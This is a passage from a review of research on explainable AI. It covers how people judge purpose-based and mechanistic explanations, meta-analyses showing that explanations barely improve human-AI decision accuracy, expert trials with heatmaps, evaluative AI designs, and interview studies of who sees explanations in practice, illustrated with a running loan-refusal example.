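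In the second study, 382 other people each watched one animation and rated 13 explanations of it, so each explanation received five to seven ratings. The raters also coded the explanations. They judged on five-point scales how much each one concerned the car's goals, other road users, and the road layout or traffic laws. They also counted the causes it mentioned and decided whether it was contrastive (the researchers' plainer word for counterfactual). They then rated whether it was satisfying, complete and detailed enough, and whether it helped them judge when to trust the car. The ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into one measure of quality.

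Explanations written for the mechanistic and teleological questions scored higher on quality than counterfactual ones, but only slightly. The estimated advantages were 0.10 for mechanistic explanations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14) and 0.09 for teleological ones (0.05 to 0.13). For trust, both advantages were 0.04, and the interval for teleological explanations included zero. Ratings varied far more within each mode, as these answers about the car at the crossing show:

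| Question | A highly rated answer | A poorly rated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Teleological | It was obeying the law and keeping pedestrians safe (4.8) | It followed the directions (2.06) |
| Mechanistic | Two pedestrians made it stop, and the sharp turn made it slow down (4.78) | The zebra crossing influenced it a bit (2) |
| Counterfactual | With no pedestrians, it could have sped up at once (4.33) | It could have kept going and perhaps hit people (2.13) |

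Whichever question an explanation answered, raters thought it better and more useful for judging trust if they also thought it mentioned the car's goals. This was the best predictor of both ratings. Gyevnar and colleagues compared statistical models using the Akaike information criterion, on which a lower score means a better fit, and leaving out the goals rating worsened the fit most. Their model of quality scored 14,262 without the rating for goals, 14,139 without the one for road layout and laws, and 14,108 without the one for other road users. For trust, the scores were 14,712, 14,633 and 14,577.

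Participants also mentioned purposes without being asked to. Of the 361 plain descriptions, 38% contained phrases such as "in order to" or "waited to", though "waited to" is weak evidence that the writer had a purpose in mind. Raters found at least two modes in 73% of the 986 explanations.

Explanations written for the two questions did equally well, so these results do not show that people prefer purposes to mechanisms. The advantage of perceived purpose is only a correlation. The same people judged how much an explanation concerned goals and how good it was, so someone who liked an explanation may have rated it generously on both. Raters also did not know the car's destination, so an explanation that mentioned it gave them new information, while they could already see the pedestrians.

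The counterfactual explanations were also at a disadvantage because the people who wrote them had described how events could have gone differently, but raters judged them as explanations of why the car acted as it did. In an earlier experiment by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne, which Gyevnar and colleagues discuss, an app decided whether someone had drunk too much to drive. Participants found a counterfactual ("if the person had drunk 3 units") more satisfying than a statement that 5 units had put the person over the limit. A lender that rejects applicants who score below 0.45 is more like this app than like a car in traffic, so the driving results are a poor reason to stop giving loan applicants counterfactuals.

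### When people accept a purpose

Psychologists have found that people do not accept every purpose they hear. Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, gave 36 Harvard undergraduates stories in which someone changed an object, such as a park owner who enlarged her caves. In one version, she wanted them to echo. In another, she noticed that tourists liked large caves but didn't know that the echo was the reason. In a third, she enlarged them by accident. The students then judged several answers to the question of why the caves were large, and could accept more than one. The purpose was that larger caves echo, and the mechanism was simply that she had enlarged them. Across all the stories, which also involved tools and animals, they accepted these shares of the answers:

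| How the change came about | Accepted the purpose | Accepted the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Someone intended the benefit | 86% | 100% |
| The benefit led to the change, but nobody intended it | 50% | 92% |
| By accident | 17% | 97% |

So most students accepted a purpose only if it had helped to bring about the change. Later experiments in the same paper added a second condition, that the process must fit a predictable pattern. Lombrozo and Carey suggest that explanations serve to pick out information people can use to predict or influence future events. For example, someone explaining a forest fire mentions the campfire but not the oxygen, although the fire needed both.

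The lender's cut-off resembles the first kind of story, because the lender chose it to limit its losses. The model's penalty for low income is closer to the second. Training produced the penalty because it made predictions more accurate, but nobody had to intend it. If people judge software as these students judged caves, they will readily accept that the cut-off has a purpose but disagree about whether the penalty has one.

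### The appeal of irrelevant detail

A reductive explanation describes something in terms of smaller parts or more basic processes, as mechanistic interpretability does with neural networks. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, tested whether such detail makes an explanation seem better even when it explains nothing. They asked 259 people to rate explanations from six sciences on a scale from −3 to 3. One explanation was that male anole lizards bob their heads at other males to defend their territory. Some participants read only this, while others read a version of similar length that added that aggression is associated with higher testosterone. Experts had confirmed that the additions explained nothing further.

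Explanations with the irrelevant detail received an average rating of 1.26, compared with 1.04 for those without it. Good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53, a difference more than five times as large. In social science, the irrelevant detail lowered ratings.

Even this small effect may not be real. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) failed to reproduce it in three preregistered experiments, some with identical materials, reported in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records another failure. But that attempt also found no clear preference for good explanations over bad ones, so it may have been a poor test.

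There is stronger evidence for a narrower effect, in which irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations of psychology seem better. In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) cite a review of 60 experiments that found a mild effect among laypeople. In their own online study of 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. But when 887 of their students each rated one explanation of a single finding, a good explanation scored lower with the neuroscience (0.28) than without it (0.83).

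A diagram of a network's internal units might impress a refused loan applicant in the same way, whether or not she learned anything useful from it. This is only a plausible guess, because none of these experiments tested explanations of AI.

### How the findings fit together

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what participants were comparing. Hopkins and colleagues compared explanations with and without extra detail, and did not ask participants to choose between a mechanism and a purpose. When they added detail about hormones to the better lizard explanation, it still included the purpose, defending territory. Lombrozo and Carey's students could accept both kinds of answer, and most accepted both when someone had intended the benefit.

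How people interpret "why" also depends on the object. In *Implicit questions shape information preferences* (2020), Joo, Yousif and Keil conclude that people take a "why" question to be about purpose when it concerns an animal or a human-made object, but about origin when it concerns a non-living natural thing. A self-driving car is human-made and also seems to act, so people have two reasons to interpret "why did it stop?" as a question about purpose. Someone who asks how the car detected the pedestrians, by contrast, wants to know the mechanism.

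People who want a mechanism may not want much depth. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, asked 82 people which methods scientists should use to study various phenomena. Participants generally chose methods from the science that covers the phenomenon or from the next more basic one, and did not always choose physics. Nearly all of Lombrozo and Carey's students accepted a mechanism stated in one short sentence.

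Public demand is therefore a weak explanation for the field's focus on models. People readily accept causal explanations, but the causes in these experiments were pedestrians, hormones and a park owner with a plan for her caves. No participant chose between an account of a model's internals and a reason for using the model. There is some evidence that people care whether an explanation is faithful. *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) reports a survey in which over half of participants rated truthful explanations of an AI's actual decision process as essential or very desirable, and over half said the same of explanations that are easy to understand. But participants could rate both highly, so the answers do not show which they would give up if they could not have both.

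### When people want an explanation at all

People's preferences among explanations matter only if they read the explanations. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue in *Not All Explanations Are Sought* that researchers wrongly assume people always want explanations. Their paper applies a psychological theory by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein to AI and contains no new data. According to the theory, people decide whether to seek information by estimating whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel and whether it will improve their understanding.

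The refused applicant's estimates might conflict, since reading about a missed payment she can't undo may be unpleasant but still help her make sense of the refusal. Beretta and Rinzivillo add that people often misjudge what information is worth to them. Someone might keep asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome, wrongly believing that understanding the prediction will help prevent the outcome. Another person might skip the explanation because the system is usually right, or avoid a list of its limitations because reading it makes them anxious.

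These predictions are plausible, but the theory can explain almost any behaviour after the fact, whether the applicant reads the explanation (she overestimated her control) or ignores it (she wanted to avoid bad news). To test the theory, a lender could ask refused applicants how useful, upsetting and informative they expect an explanation to be, then record who opens it. Gyevnar and colleagues asked their raters how much an explanation would help and why they might want one. They left the answers out of their analysis but published them.

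### Goals the system may not have

A teleological explanation can seem plausible but mislead people about what a system has learned, a risk that the driving ratings could not reveal. For example, "The car stopped to protect the pedestrians" suggests that the car detects people and acts to keep them safe. If the car had instead learned to stop at painted stripes, the explanation would still sound right at every crossing, but someone who believed it might step into the road where there were no stripes, expecting the car to stop.

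People may be slow to notice such an error. *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2018) reports five experiments with 852 participants, which found that people judge a purpose partly by how well it fits the thing's form. A good fit can mislead them. Noses, for example, hold up glasses well but did not evolve for that. Participants were more likely to accept scientifically unjustified purposes when the fit was good, and they relied less on mechanisms to judge explanations when they had information about function. Stopping at a crossing fits the purpose of protecting people well, which may be why few people would think to ask about the stripes.

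Gyevnar and colleagues found that explanations by people who thought the car drove itself did not differ in quality or perceived purpose from those by people who had not been told so. They conclude that people readily describe machines in terms of goals and beliefs. But the raters in the second study all read questions that described the car as self-driving, so the experiment did not test whether people hold explanations of human drivers to a different standard. People can also speak of a machine's goals without believing that it has a mind, as when someone says that a car "doesn't want to start". This way of speaking seems to have limits. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), the human terms in the explanations people expected from robots mostly concerned perception, desire and thinking, and very few concerned feelings or choices.

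Describing an AI system as having goals can shift blame, even when the description is figurative. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after an accident, a company could describe its car as if it were a human driver and so draw attention away from the designers. They also suggest citing the bank's financial goals to explain a refused loan, which is a safer use of purpose. The bank could write that it refuses applicants with scores below 0.45 to limit its losses. This attributes the purpose to the bank, which does have goals, and avoids the philosophical dispute over whether a model can have reasons.

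### What the ratings can show

Preference ratings are good evidence of what people find satisfying, which matters in practice because people may ignore an explanation they dislike. But the driving study did not test raters' understanding. Even the trust rating recorded only whether they felt better able to judge when to trust the car. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that satisfaction can differ from understanding and leave open whether teleological explanations help people predict what a car will do.

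People tend to overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. Liquin and Lombrozo cite an experiment by Adam Alter and colleagues in which prompting participants to think about functions made them overestimate more. Someone who knows what a car is for may feel that they also know how it works.

Researchers could test whether an explanation helps people understand the car by giving some people the teleological explanation of the stop, others the mechanistic one and others none, and then asking them to predict what the car will do in new scenes. The first scene could show a pedestrian stepping out where there is no crossing, and the second an empty crossing. If the car stops only for painted stripes, people who understand it will predict that it drives on in the first scene and stops in the second. The explanation people find most satisfying could easily lead them to predict the opposite.

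## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

In the technocentric framing, one purpose of explanations is to make people more productive by helping them make better decisions. Researchers have tested whether explanations do this in many trials, by asking participants to judge cases with known answers, such as whether a past borrower repaid a loan, and counting how often they are right.

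### Separating the explanation from the advice

In a complete trial, one group works alone, a second sees an AI system's advice, and a third sees the advice with an explanation. Only comparing the second and third groups shows the effect of the explanation. Suppose loan officers judge old applications and are right 65% of the time alone, 74% with the model's advice, and 75% with the advice and an attribution chart. The officers with the chart do ten points better than those who work alone, but the chart adds only one of those points.

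Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a further problem with many early studies that seemed to favour explanations. The AI was more accurate than the people it was helping, so anything that persuaded people to agree with it would raise their accuracy, even if they understood the AI no better. In one study, people alone correctly sorted 51.1% of hotel reviews into genuine and fake, people with the AI's help sorted 74.6%, and the AI alone sorted 87.0%.

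### How to calculate appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers need to know what people would have answered without the advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, point out that someone who ends up agreeing with correct advice may have had the right answer all along. They therefore asked participants for an answer before showing the advice, and used two ratios:

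- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which people switch to the right answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which people keep the right answer, out of those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a loan officer and the model disagree about 50 old applications. The model is right about 40 of them and the officer about 10. With advice alone, she switches in 30 of the 40 and keeps her answer in 4 of the 10. The table compares this with what might happen if the lender added an explanation:

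| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice | 30 of 40 (0.75) | 34 of 40 (0.85) |
| Keeps her right answer against wrong advice | 4 of 10 (0.40) | 2 of 10 (0.20) |
| Right in the end | 34 of 50 | 36 of 50 |

Her accuracy improves, although she catches half as many of the model's errors. The explanation has only made her more willing to agree with the model, and she would have scored even higher, 40 of 50, by always following it. On a harder batch, where she and the model were each right on 20 of the 40 disputed applications, the same ratios would give her 23 right answers without the explanation and 21 with it. Whether a trial finds that an explanation helps or harms can therefore depend on how often the AI is wrong.

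Real ratios can be similar to the invented ones. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) had 52 people diagnose a fictional bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with AI advice that came without explanations and was right for 28 of the 40 pictures. Participants with little at stake had median ratios of 0.61 for relative AI reliance and 0.42 for relative self-reliance. The others, who had more at stake, believed they could earn three times the bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening. They took longer to decide, but their median ratios were 0.67 and 0.33. These differences could be due to chance, though a simpler measure also showed that people with more at stake accepted more wrong advice. This makes it less likely that people follow bad advice in experiments only because nothing depends on their answers.

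Casolin and colleagues used the ratios to compare styles of explanation among 274 participants. Reliance was no better with feature attributions, examples of similar cases or both than with advice alone. Explanations with examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw these explanations relied more on wrong advice.

### The early disappointments

Bansal and colleagues ran one of the first large trials in which people could not improve their accuracy just by always agreeing with the AI. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer questions from a law school admission test, and chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that mattered in a review or gave a written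 argument for an answer to a test question.

In every condition Bansal and colleagues tested, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the AI's confidence figure. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Human experts had written some of the explanations, so the poor quality of algorithmic explanations does not fully account for the result. Explaining the alternative answer whenever the AI was unsure did not significantly improve accuracy either.

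When explanations fail to improve decisions, one possible reason is that people barely think about them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested ways of making people think, such as having them make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, or making them wait for the advice. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing explanations. However, participants preferred the designs that helped them less, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) notes that these designs did not improve overall performance compared with ordinary explanations.

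*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined results from nine articles with comparable measures of accuracy. It expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People given AI advice with explanations were more accurate than people without help by 0.59, a moderate effect. They were more accurate than people given AI advice without explanations by only 0.07, which could easily be chance.

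### What has changed by 2026

The newest meta-analysis has three times as many articles. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 4,589 participants for the comparison with no help and 7,706 for the comparison with unexplained advice:

| | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 9 | 27 |
| Explained advice against no help | 0.59 | 0.52 |
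| Explained against unexplained advice | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 95% confidence interval for explained against unexplained | −0.15 to 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The estimate has hardly changed and is still very small, but it is now precise enough to distinguish from zero. If loan officers' accuracy typically differed by ten percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would amount to about one point.

Even that may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in the high-risk studies and 0.05 in the low-risk studies, where it was no longer significant.

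Haag also compared kinds of explanation. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. The result for counterfactuals is particularly uncertain, so it is weak evidence against them. The comparison provides no evidence that attribution became the usual method because it improves decisions more than the alternatives do.

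#### Fluent explanations and wrong advice

Several trials from 2026 found the same problem in newer settings. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered hard questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing an explanation as well. Their confidence rose at the last stage although their accuracy did not. Participants had already answered twice and may have been reluctant to change their minds again, so the design could hide a small benefit from the explanations.

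Language models can now write explanations that read much more naturally than a chart. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people relied on an AI more when it came with such explanations, but were no more accurate. Much of the added reliance came in cases where the AI was wrong. This last result comes from an unplanned analysis, but it agrees with what Bansal and colleagues found using highlighted words as explanations.

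A more favourable trial, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave combined advice, and by 3.8 points when it split the advice into parts. But participants did not get better at noticing errors. They overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement therefore came from people following correct advice more often.

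#### Whether people read the explanations

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered by accident that some people pay little attention to explanations. Their participants predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and could revise their answer. To catch careless participants, one explanation included a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. Across the study, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 44.8% of cases.

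The participants improved from 65.5% correct to 72.3% after seeing the suggestions, and those who decided quickly did about as well as those who took their time, so they were not simply lazy. The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. Few people would study an explanation of something they already believed. This supports Beretta and Rinzivillo's argument that people seek explanations only when they expect to gain something from them, but it also suggests that explanations are an unreliable way to alert people to errors they don't suspect.

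Explanations also take time, which counts against them on the productivity standard. In the same study, people took about twice as long to make their final decision when highlighting explained the AI's suggestion, and about four times as long when written text explained it.

Researchers are also testing other remedies for poor reliance, with mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies with objective measures. Interventions helped in seven studies, harmed in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices. Experts might use explanations better because they can compare them with what they already know.

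### Factory workers and radiologists

The strongest results in favour of explanations come from experiments with experts. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the other, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

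All participants saw a score from 0 to 100, on which a low number meant that the AI had probably found a defect or lesion. In half of the conditions, they also saw a heatmap showing where it might be. Because only 14% of the images in each experiment contained a defect or lesion, the study used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on normal and abnormal images. Someone who approved every circuit board would get 50%.

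| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed correct predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With heatmaps, the workers followed the AI's correct predictions more often and caught more of its wrong ones, and nearly three quarters of them did better than the AI alone. They took about five seconds an image, no longer than without heatmaps. These results are a clear success by the technocentric standard.

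The radiologists' results are more like the invented loan officer's. Those who saw heatmaps followed correct predictions more often but overruled fewer wrong ones. Both groups found 90.4% of lesions, and the group with heatmaps did better because it raised fewer false alarms. That is valuable, since a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary scan, but it does not show that the heatmaps helped radiologists detect the AI's mistakes.

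#### Why heatmaps helped there

Expertise explains little of the difference from earlier trials. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. Other trials with experts have found much smaller benefits. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well, but the last increase was not significant. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians who used heatmaps to diagnose genetic syndromes from faces considered the support useful, but it had little effect on their performance.

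The task probably matters more. Casolin and colleagues describe five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues which suggest that people check an AI's advice when checking is easy and being right is worth the effort. The factory heatmap made checking very easy, because a worker who knows where to look can often see that a component is missing, and the workers also had a picture of a faultless board for comparison. An attribution chart helps a loan officer much less, because she can't tell from a low income or a missed payment whether the applicant will default.

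The factory heatmap was also unusual as an explanation because it marked where the board differed from a faultless one, and therefore where the defect might be. A genetic syndrome, by contrast, may show in the proportions of a whole face, and a doctor can see from a coloured patch which area influenced the model but not what the model detected there. The factory workers could have used the heatmap just as well without learning anything about how the model worked. To find out whether they benefited from the explanation or just from being shown the location, researchers would need to add a group who saw a plain circle around the suspected defect.

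Explanations in doctors' own terms may also help, though the evidence is less conclusive. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, gave 76 dermatologists an AI that named the established signs of melanoma and marked where they appeared. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 82.7% with these explanations and 79.9% with only the AI's diagnosis, though 20 of them did worse with the explanations. Every dermatologist saw the same 16 images first without the explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images a second time.

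Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations on 101 radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases, either alone or with one form of help from GPT-4. Those who read its step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

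However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It got 16 of the 20 cases right, against 15 in the plain format, so a radiologist who copied every answer would have gained five percentage points without reading the reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this also removes the cases where GPT-4's help made the most difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for its correctness still found an advantage for the reasoning. The trial shows that step-by-step answers can help doctors, but not how much of the help comes from the explanation.

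### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller, who had earlier surveyed how people explain things to one another, blamed the usual design, in which an AI gives a recommendation and then justifies it. He thought this encouraged people to consider only that option. In 2023 he proposed "evaluative AI", which leaves out the recommendation and shows evidence for and against each option a person is considering. A doctor who suspected influenza, for example, could ask what in the patient's record supports or contradicts it, and then do the same for pneumonia.

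Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version using a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a fact x, it is

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ].

Suppose 40% of borrowers who defaulted had missed an earlier payment, compared with 10% of those who repaid. A missed payment is four times as common among defaulters, so its weight in favour of default is log 4, or about 1.39. A fact equally common in both groups has a weight of zero, and one rarer among defaulters has a negative weight.

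Le and colleagues asked members of the public to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price from six features, such as age and location. One group saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third, the evaluative group, saw evidence for all three prices but no prediction. The evaluative group made the best decisions. They relied less on wrong predictions than the group that saw the prediction, although they missed slightly more correct ones.

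This is encouraging, but the participants may not have escaped the AI's influence as much as the design suggests. The three prices were equally common in the data, so the AI's prediction was the price with the most total evidence. Anyone who compared the totals could work out the hidden recommendation.

Kornowicz's experiment gave a less favourable result. In it, 375 people in Germany used 20 facts about each of four individuals to estimate the probability that the individual earned more than the median income. He scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

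| Help from the AI | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| All the evidence, no recommendation | 0.185 |
| None | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence on request, no recommendation (evaluative AI) | 0.230 |

The evaluative group had the worst average, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance. The experiment therefore does not show that evaluative AI helps or that it does harm. A benefit would also have been hard to detect, since even a plain recommendation did not help significantly and each person made only four estimates.

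The designs differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Kornowicz hid the evidence until participants clicked for it, and only 63% of the evaluative group opened all of it in every round. He also offered only two options, so any fact that supported one counted equally against the other, which made his evidence an ordinary SHAP attribution split into two lists. Le and colleagues gave people more to compare by offering three prices. Neither experiment tested experts making rare and serious decisions, where Miller expected the approach to be most useful.

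A related idea is to show people the material behind an AI's answer as well as an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that in a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, those who said they relied less on the AI made more use of the underlying evidence, while those who said they relied more on it used its explanations. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the AI may have gone to the evidence for that reason.

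### The people the decisions are about

Nearly all of these trials measure accuracy, time or reliance, and some also collect ratings of confidence or mental effort. Meta-analyses narrow the evidence further. Haag excluded 101 reports that did not measure task performance, and acknowledges that accuracy gives only a partial view of what explanations do.

These experiments also test only the people making the decisions. In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants judged which students might need extra help, but no student learned of a prediction or had a chance to answer it. Attribution charts might not make loan officers more accurate, but they could still alert a refused applicant to an error in her record, such as the disputed phone bill.

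The lender could test whether explanations help people contest decisions by sending some refused applicants an explanation and others a plain refusal. It could then count how many in each group appealed, how many could say what they were disputing, and how many appeals uncovered a real error. Researchers would have to ask the applicants themselves whether they felt the lender had treated them with respect and what the refusal meant to them.

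## Interviews and field studies of people who use AI at work

In experiments, researchers choose to show participants explanations, but at work, employers and software designers decide who sees an explanation, and often nobody sees one. Researchers have studied these workplace decisions mainly by interviewing people who build and use AI systems, and sometimes by watching them work.

### Who sees the explanations

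*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used such tools. About half of that group were research scientists or engineers, a third were executives, and the rest were professors who had advised companies.

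Attribution was by far the most common method, usually as Shapley values. The main users were the engineers who built the models, and they used it to check whether a model relied on sensible features. Experts such as loan officers came second. Of eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues list as examples, five served engineers, the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none served the people the decisions were about.

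One organisation in the study helped financial institutions explain their credit models. Risk analysts reviewed Shapley values before a model went into use, and loan officers could look at them afterwards. Applicants did not see them, although the organisation hoped to change this. Applicants would have received explanations of the form "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Such an explanation might well prompt an applicant to ask whether a lender should consider age at all.

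Organisations had mostly practical reasons for not showing explanations to the public. Explanations often disagreed with what experts knew, because the models had learned correlations that were not causal, and organisations wanted their engineers to deal with this first. Some methods were too slow, and some explanations might have exposed private data. For example, an insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation took too long. It also kept picking out the same few drivers, who influenced every premium even though they were unlike the other customers.

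The insurer had tried to give its customers an explanation, which complicates the argument that companies withhold explanations to protect themselves. However, employees have little reason to tell an interviewer that their company prefers to withhold explanations from customers, and the researchers did not interview the customers.

Machine-learning specialists were still the largest audience in the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, though it was too small to establish a trend.

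### What data scientists see in a chart

If explanations mostly serve engineers, they should at least work for them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), tested whether they do at a large technology company. They first asked six data scientists what usually goes wrong in their work, then built six common problems into an exercise using 1994 US census data, in which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. One problem was missing values filled in with the average. To imitate this, the researchers changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

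Eleven other data scientists then explored the data and the model while the researchers watched. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input so that people can plot and read each one.

On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding one. Only four noticed the problem with age. Another participant saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were public and widely used, and this popularity also helped SHAP spread.

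Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts relabeled so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable but just as willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all respondents thought the model was ready to deploy. People read the additive model's charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP's.

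The participants had not collected the data or built the model, and someone who had worked with the data for months might have spotted the jump immediately. Still, the study weakens the common defence that technical explanations at least suit technical people.

### The questions users ask

Liao, Gruen and Miller, in *Questioning the AI* (2020), started with users' questions instead of the available tools. They interviewed 20 designers at IBM, for 45 to 60 minutes each, about products whose users wanted to understand the AI. Most of these products supported analysis or decision-making. According to Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, the interviews covered 16 applications and led to a list of more than 50 questions in nine categories. Each category has an equivalent in the loan case:

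| Category | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model score people? | By income and payment record, with an extra penalty for two problems |
| Why | Why did she score 0.10? | Her low income and missed payment |
| Why not | Why was she refused when her neighbour was approved? | The missed payment |
| How to be that | What would have got her the loan? | A clean payment record |
| How to still be this | What could change without getting her the loan? | Her income |
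| What if | What if her neighbour missed a payment? | His score would fall from 0.50 to 0.10 |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Requires records of past loans |
| Data | Which borrowers did it learn from? | Requires records of its training |
| Output | What happens to the score? | The lender approves 0.45 or above |

Explaining how the model works answers the first six questions. The other three require facts about the model's results, its data and the lender's procedures, so even users of business software want to know more than how a model works. Liao and Varshney recommend collecting users' questions before choosing a technique, such as attribution for "why" or counterfactuals for "how to be that". This order is human-centred, although most of the techniques already existed.

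None of the nine categories covers who chose the rule or whether it is fair, perhaps because the designers were describing people who use AI products. A refused applicant might well have added a category for these questions. Other interview research has a similar limit. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) bases its account of industry practice on 22 practitioners who worked with machine-learning models. Much of the information about users in these studies is therefore second-hand.

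### Liking an explanation without acting on it

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, built a prototype that forecasts how many nurses a hospital ward will need and suggests changes to its shift plan. At a hospital, they tested it with 12 ward managers and assistant managers, who plan shifts, and four nurses, who work them. They questioned the participants and also recorded what they did.

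Each participant accepted or declined six suggestions without explanations and six with them. The explanations were short phrases such as "reduction of overstaffing". They were faithful, because the program took each one from the part of its scoring formula that the suggested change improved most. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
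| Suggestions accepted, out of six (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in decisions, out of 7 (mean) | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time spent on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |

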